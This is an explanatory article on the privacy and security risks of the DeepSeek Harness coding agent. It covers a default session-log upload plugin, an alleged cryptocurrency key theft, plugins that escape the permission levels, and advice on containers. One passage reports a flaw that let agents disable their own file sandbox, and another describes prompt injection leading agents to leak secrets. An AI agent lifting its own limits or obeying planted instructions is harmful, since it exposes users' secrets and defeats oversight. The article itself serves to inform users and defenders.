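DeepSeek's *Data Processing Statement* (2026), which was online on launch day, calls the harness "local-first" and promises to keep session content, tool results, file paths, logs and API keys on the user's device by default and not to upload them "without the user's consent". Read literally, this can't be true for anyone who uses DeepSeek's API, because the API must receive the session content to answer. DeepSeek may count entering an API key and sending a message as consent.

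DeepSeek also reserves the right to collect anonymized configuration details and lists of projects. Users can turn these reports off or send them to another address. DeepSeek doesn't explain in the statement how it anonymizes the project lists, and a folder named after a client could reveal who the client is even without the user's name.

| Data | Where it goes | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, files the agent has read, command results | The company running the model | Use a model on your own computer |
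| Session log | Your own disk and, by default, DeepSeek | Disable the upload plugin |
| Configuration details and project lists | DeepSeek | Turn off reporting |
| Web searches, MCP requests and whatever a plugin sends | The company or person running that service | Leave the service or plugin out |

Running DeepSeek's models through another host keeps ordinary requests away from DeepSeek, but the user then has to trust the host. IT之家's *近200万条请求揭开AI隐私漏洞* (2026) describes a test in which HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, sent AI providers nearly two million requests containing traceable bait. He found that hackers were stealing prompts and resellers were leaking data. According to the article, prompts can leak even from services that promise "zero data retention". Resellers pass requests on to another company, so using a reseller for its low price means at least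 one more business can read the user's code.

### What DeepSeek's terms allow

DeepSeek (2026) last updated its general privacy policy on February 10, six months before it released the harness. The policy lets DeepSeek use people's input to train and improve its models. DeepSeek stores the data in China and keeps input for as long as the person has an account, and it can keep data for other reasons, such as improving its services or defending legal claims. It can also share data with law enforcement and other public authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. Many companies have a similar clause, but Chinese authorities can more easily demand data that is stored in China.

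The policy describes services for creating and talking to chatbots, and includes a request not to provide sensitive personal data. Chatbot users can practically follow this request because they type or paste all the text themselves. But an agent chooses many of the files it reads, so the user may not know that it has opened a sensitive one.

Programmers mostly reach DeepSeek's models through the API, which has its own terms. *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, a blog post by cncsmonster, compares them with the chatbot's terms. DeepSeek tells chatbot users that it may use some of their conversations to develop its technology, and lets them opt out. The API terms refer to the privacy policy, but they neither permit training on API data nor rule it out. The API also has no opt-out setting, so turning off training in the chatbot may not cover the harness.

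cncsmonster advises API users to assume that DeepSeek does train on their data. That seems a sensible precaution, although silence in the terms isn't evidence that it does. According to the same comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train on data from their paid APIs, and OpenAI has done so since March 2023. The post is older than DeepSeek Harness, so DeepSeek may have changed its terms since.

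Under DeepSeek's terms of use, the rules for a particular function take priority over the general terms when the two conflict. If the harness's data statement counts as such rules, its promise to ask for consent would override anything broader in the general terms. But the promise covers only what the program uploads, not what DeepSeek does with the data afterwards.

Privacy laws give people rights over information about themselves, which may not include a company's source code. A company that wants DeepSeek to keep its code confidential would need a contract that requires this.

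### The session-log upload

On November 29, 0xAA, the founder of WTF Academy, published an investigation into the theft of a friend's cryptocurrency. The friend, who posts as Lee, had kept a wallet's private key in a `.env` file, where programmers often store passwords and settings. A private key is a secret number that lets anyone who has it control the wallet's funds. Lee said that DeepSeek Harness had processed the file without hiding the key. Lee first estimated the losses at about $500,000 across 15 to 20 wallets and later raised the figure towards $1 million, according to *DeepSeek Harness Blamed for $1M Crypto Theft After Uploading Session Logs* (Faisal, 2026).

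Lee blames the plugin `dsh-session-log-deepseek`, which is on by default. Faisal, citing the project's documentation, reports that the plugin adds a session-log field of up to 8 MiB to every model request. According to the documentation, this field "may expose" the working folder, copies of the system prompt, and what the user and the model wrote.

A security researcher, ScarletKc, read the code of version 0.2.2-rc.5 and monitored its network traffic. The program sent conversation histories, system prompts, the contents of files its tools had read, command results and details of the project folder.

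The 8 MiB size limit excludes very little, since it allows about 2.1 million tokens per request at roughly four bytes per token. The 50-step task used earlier to estimate DeepSeek's traffic ends with 108,000 tokens of context, so one request could carry the text of about 19 such tasks.

Much of this text would reach DeepSeek even without the plugin. If Lee's agent read the `.env` file while using a model on DeepSeek's API, the ordinary request already contained the key, so disabling the plugin wouldn't have kept it from DeepSeek.

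The plugin makes more difference when the log contains text that is no longer included in ordinary requests. Suppose an agent reads a password at step 3 and the harness summarizes the conversation at step 50. If the summary leaves out the password, the model stops receiving it, but the log still contains it. The log may also include work that the user did earlier in the session with another company's model.

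The upload is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's promise in August to keep logs on the device unless the user consents. DeepSeek could argue that it disclosed the upload in the plugin documentation, but most people who download a desktop app never read that. Asking on first launch would be a much clearer way to get consent. Faisal doesn't give DeepSeek's reason for collecting the logs. Records of tool calls and their results would help DeepSeek find faults. They would also help it train models to work better in the harness, which it plans to do.

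A user can turn off the upload with one line of configuration, and should be able to check with `--dump-config` that the plugin is disabled. But Faisal points out that if the user turns the upload back on, the plugin resumes where it left off. Someone who disables it on Monday for a confidential project and enables it again on Thursday may therefore send DeepSeek the records from the days in between.

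It's less clear whether people who use the harness only with Claude or a model on their own computer also send logs. Faisal says the logs travel with requests to DeepSeek's API, which suggests that these users don't send them, but disabling the plugin is still the safest choice. DeepSeek hadn't commented publicly by December 3, and Faisal reports no change to the default.

### Did the upload lead to the theft?

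Nobody has shown that Lee's explanation is right. For it to be right, the key must have entered the session log, the log must have left the computer, and a thief must then have obtained the key from DeepSeek or somewhere on the way there. Lee's account supports the first step. ScarletKc's test makes the second likely, although it examined the software in general and not Lee's session. There is no public evidence for the third.

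The key could also have leaked in a more ordinary way, through malware, a malicious plugin or another coding agent reading the same `.env` file. Faisal reports that Lee could trace the suspected exposure only to DeepSeek Harness, but ruling out other causes works only if Lee thought of all of them, and malware is often designed to leave few traces.

A private key normally controls one address, so a theft from 15 to 20 wallets suggests that the thief had several keys, or a recovery phrase that generates them all. The wallets may also have belonged to more than one person. If the thief used any keys that had never been in a DeepSeek Harness session, those keys must have leaked somewhere else.

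Lee has asked other victims whether they used the same software. Many of them could say yes even if the harness didn't cause the thefts, because programmers who own cryptocurrency are also likely to try coding agents. If one person in 100,000 had a cryptocurrency wallet stolen each week for unrelated reasons, there would be about 15 thefts a week among 1.54 million users. It would be more informative to check whether the victims used DeepSeek Harness more than similar programmers who lost nothing.

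Researchers could also set a trap like Moore's. They could put the keys to wallets holding small sums in files on the same computers, have DeepSeek Harness read only half of the files, and see which wallets someone empties. If nobody took anything, the test would prove little, since a thief might ignore small sums or have had access only briefly.

Users don't need to wait for an answer to protect themselves. Faisal reports that security specialists advise replacing any password or API key that may have passed through a session. A crypto wallet's private key can't be replaced, because the wallet's address is derived from it, so the owner has to create a new wallet and move the money there.

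### What a plugin can reach

Lee's case is about a plugin from DeepSeek. Third-party plugins have at least as much freedom, and users know less about who wrote them.

In August, reporters at 雷峰网 wrote a small test plugin, installed it in the normal way and had it try nine actions at each of the harness's three permission levels. All 27 attempts succeeded. Even at the strictest level, "read-only", the plugin listed the files in the folder where programmers keep the keys they use to log in to other computers. It also read an API key, wrote a file to a temporary folder and connected to the internet.

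The permission levels apply to actions the model takes through the harness. A plugin is part of the harness, so the levels don't restrict it. It runs with the rights of the person who started the program, much like any other software.

雷峰网 complains that nearly everyone who sees the names of the three levels will take them for general safety settings. The criticism is fair, because a user who doesn't trust a new plugin might choose "read-only" before trying it, and that setting would give them no protection. DeepSeek could fix the misunderstanding with a sentence in the menu, but restricting plugins would be much harder, because a sandbox can't confine a plugin that can replace the sandbox.

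The settings restrict the model, but less than many users might expect. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) describes a flaw that let an agent lift its own file limits. DeepSeek fixed the flaw on August 27, before it was disclosed in September. Even when the sandbox works as intended, the agent can read files outside the project, as it did in Fidanov's trial. The default sandbox doesn't restrict network access either, according to DeepSeek's reference for an August version, quoted by The Hacker News.

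This matters because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or file. DeepSeek warns in its *Safe Use Policy* that an agent may follow such instructions even when they conflict with the user's task. An agent that can read files outside the project folder and connect to the internet could leak a secret, even if it can't change those files.

### Who reviews them?

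DeepSeek advises people to install plugins, MCP servers, skills, hooks and their dependencies only if they come from trusted sources and "have been reviewed". It doesn't explain who should review them, and the GitHub list linked from DeepSeek's product page is open to anyone.

雷峰网 searched the project's repository and documentation in August and found no signatures to confirm that a package came from its author and no channel for reporting security problems. The *Safe Use Policy* does give an email address for reporting vulnerabilities privately, but it has no process for removing a dangerous plugin or warning people who installed it.

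The planned marketplace could provide that, because a company that runs one can check plugins before listing them, withdraw bad ones and tell users. But Amplifying listed the marketplace's details as pending in November, and DeepSeek hadn't announced whether it would review the plugins' code.

For now, users can read a plugin's code themselves or rely on someone else in the community to check it. The Pomodoro timer in DeepSeek's demonstration has 638 lines of code, and few people who want a timer will read them or be able to judge them. Nor is the timer safe just because the user's own agent wrote it. The agent may have copied a mistake or followed a hidden instruction while writing it, and once installed, the timer has the same access as a stranger's plugin.

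A community tool called dshpkg automatically scans a plugin's code for risky patterns and gives it a grade. In an example on PyPI, the Python package index, it gave an image-generation plugin a C and advised reviewing it before installation. It had found code that starts other programs, code that goes through the computer's environment variables (where people often keep API keys), and a block of encoded text that could hide something.

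These findings don't show that the plugin is malicious. The first two were in the part that handles updates, which may legitimately need to start other programs, and the third was in what looks like a test script. The scan could also miss malicious code, because it examined the code on GitHub, while users install plugins from npm, where a dishonest author could publish different code.

An honest author's plugin can also become dangerous after installation, for instance if someone steals the author's npm password and publishes a harmful update. That update might reach only a dozen people if the plugin is an obscure skin, but could reach far more if it is dsh-market, the unofficial marketplace. People who use dsh-market to install and update other plugins are trusting its developers with more than they probably realise.

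### Which risks are DeepSeek's alone?

Many of these problems also affect Claude Code and Codex. Both send the contents of files to a company's servers when they use that company's models, and both keep session logs on the user's computer. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces* lists the log folders as `~/.claude/projects` for Claude Code and `~/.codex/sessions` for Codex. A thief with access to the computer could search these logs for passwords. Hugging Face lets people upload the raw logs to its site to share or examine them, and anyone who uploads them publicly without checking them first could accidentally publish a key.

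DeepSeek Harness differs in that, by default, it sends the model's developer the log itself as well as the text needed for the next answer. If cncsmonster's comparison still holds, Anthropic and OpenAI also promise not to train on API data, while DeepSeek makes no such promise. That promise covers their paid APIs, but many people use Claude Code and Codex with a personal subscription, which may have different rules. They would need to check the terms of their own plan.

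Plugins are a risk for Claude Code and Codex users too. A malicious Claude Code hook, for example, could read private files or send them to someone else. Both products have official plugin channels, but a plugin's presence there doesn't prove that anyone has reviewed all of its code, and these channels can't protect users who install extensions from elsewhere.

Keys can also leak from a harness developer's servers. In October, OpenCode admitted that someone had accessed an old system it was retiring without authorization, according to FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026). The breach affected 1.4% of its cloud console's users and may have exposed the API keys they had stored there for other companies' models. One victim lost $400 overnight, and another was billed more than $1,700 for a single day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined the response, and some of the exposed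 keys were revoked.

DeepSeek promises to keep users' API keys on their own computers, which would avoid this kind of breach. It would lose some of that advantage if it launched a cloud service that stored keys. A spending limit on each key would also have reduced the victims' losses, and it works with any harness.

DeepSeek's open source code has helped outsiders find problems. ScarletKc could read the code behind the upload and then compare it with the network traffic, and 雷峰网 could search the repository for missing safeguards. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source, so outsiders have to rely more on watching what the program does. But publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone reads it, and DeepSeek Harness already had more than a million daily users by the time the session-log plugin attracted public attention.

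### Keeping the agent in a separate environment

DeepSeek recommends running the harness in a virtual machine or container with limited privileges. Either one behaves like a separate computer and can reach only the files the user makes available to it. This is probably the most useful advice in DeepSeek's policy, because this setup restricts plugins as well as the model. The plugin in 雷峰网's test would have found no login keys to list if it had run in a container without them.

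A container protects the user's files only if the whole harness runs inside it. NodeOps' plugin, for example, moves the agent's files and commands to a remote sandbox, but the harness and its other plugins presumably stay on the user's computer with the same access as before. The desktop app also makes it easy to skip setting up a container, since its new audience wanted to avoid that kind of technical work.

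A container doesn't stop the harness from sending data to the model's provider, and the container has to include the project the agent is working on. If the project's `.env` file contains a real wallet's private key, the agent and its plugins can still read it. A developer can use the key of an empty test wallet in that file and keep the real key on another device.
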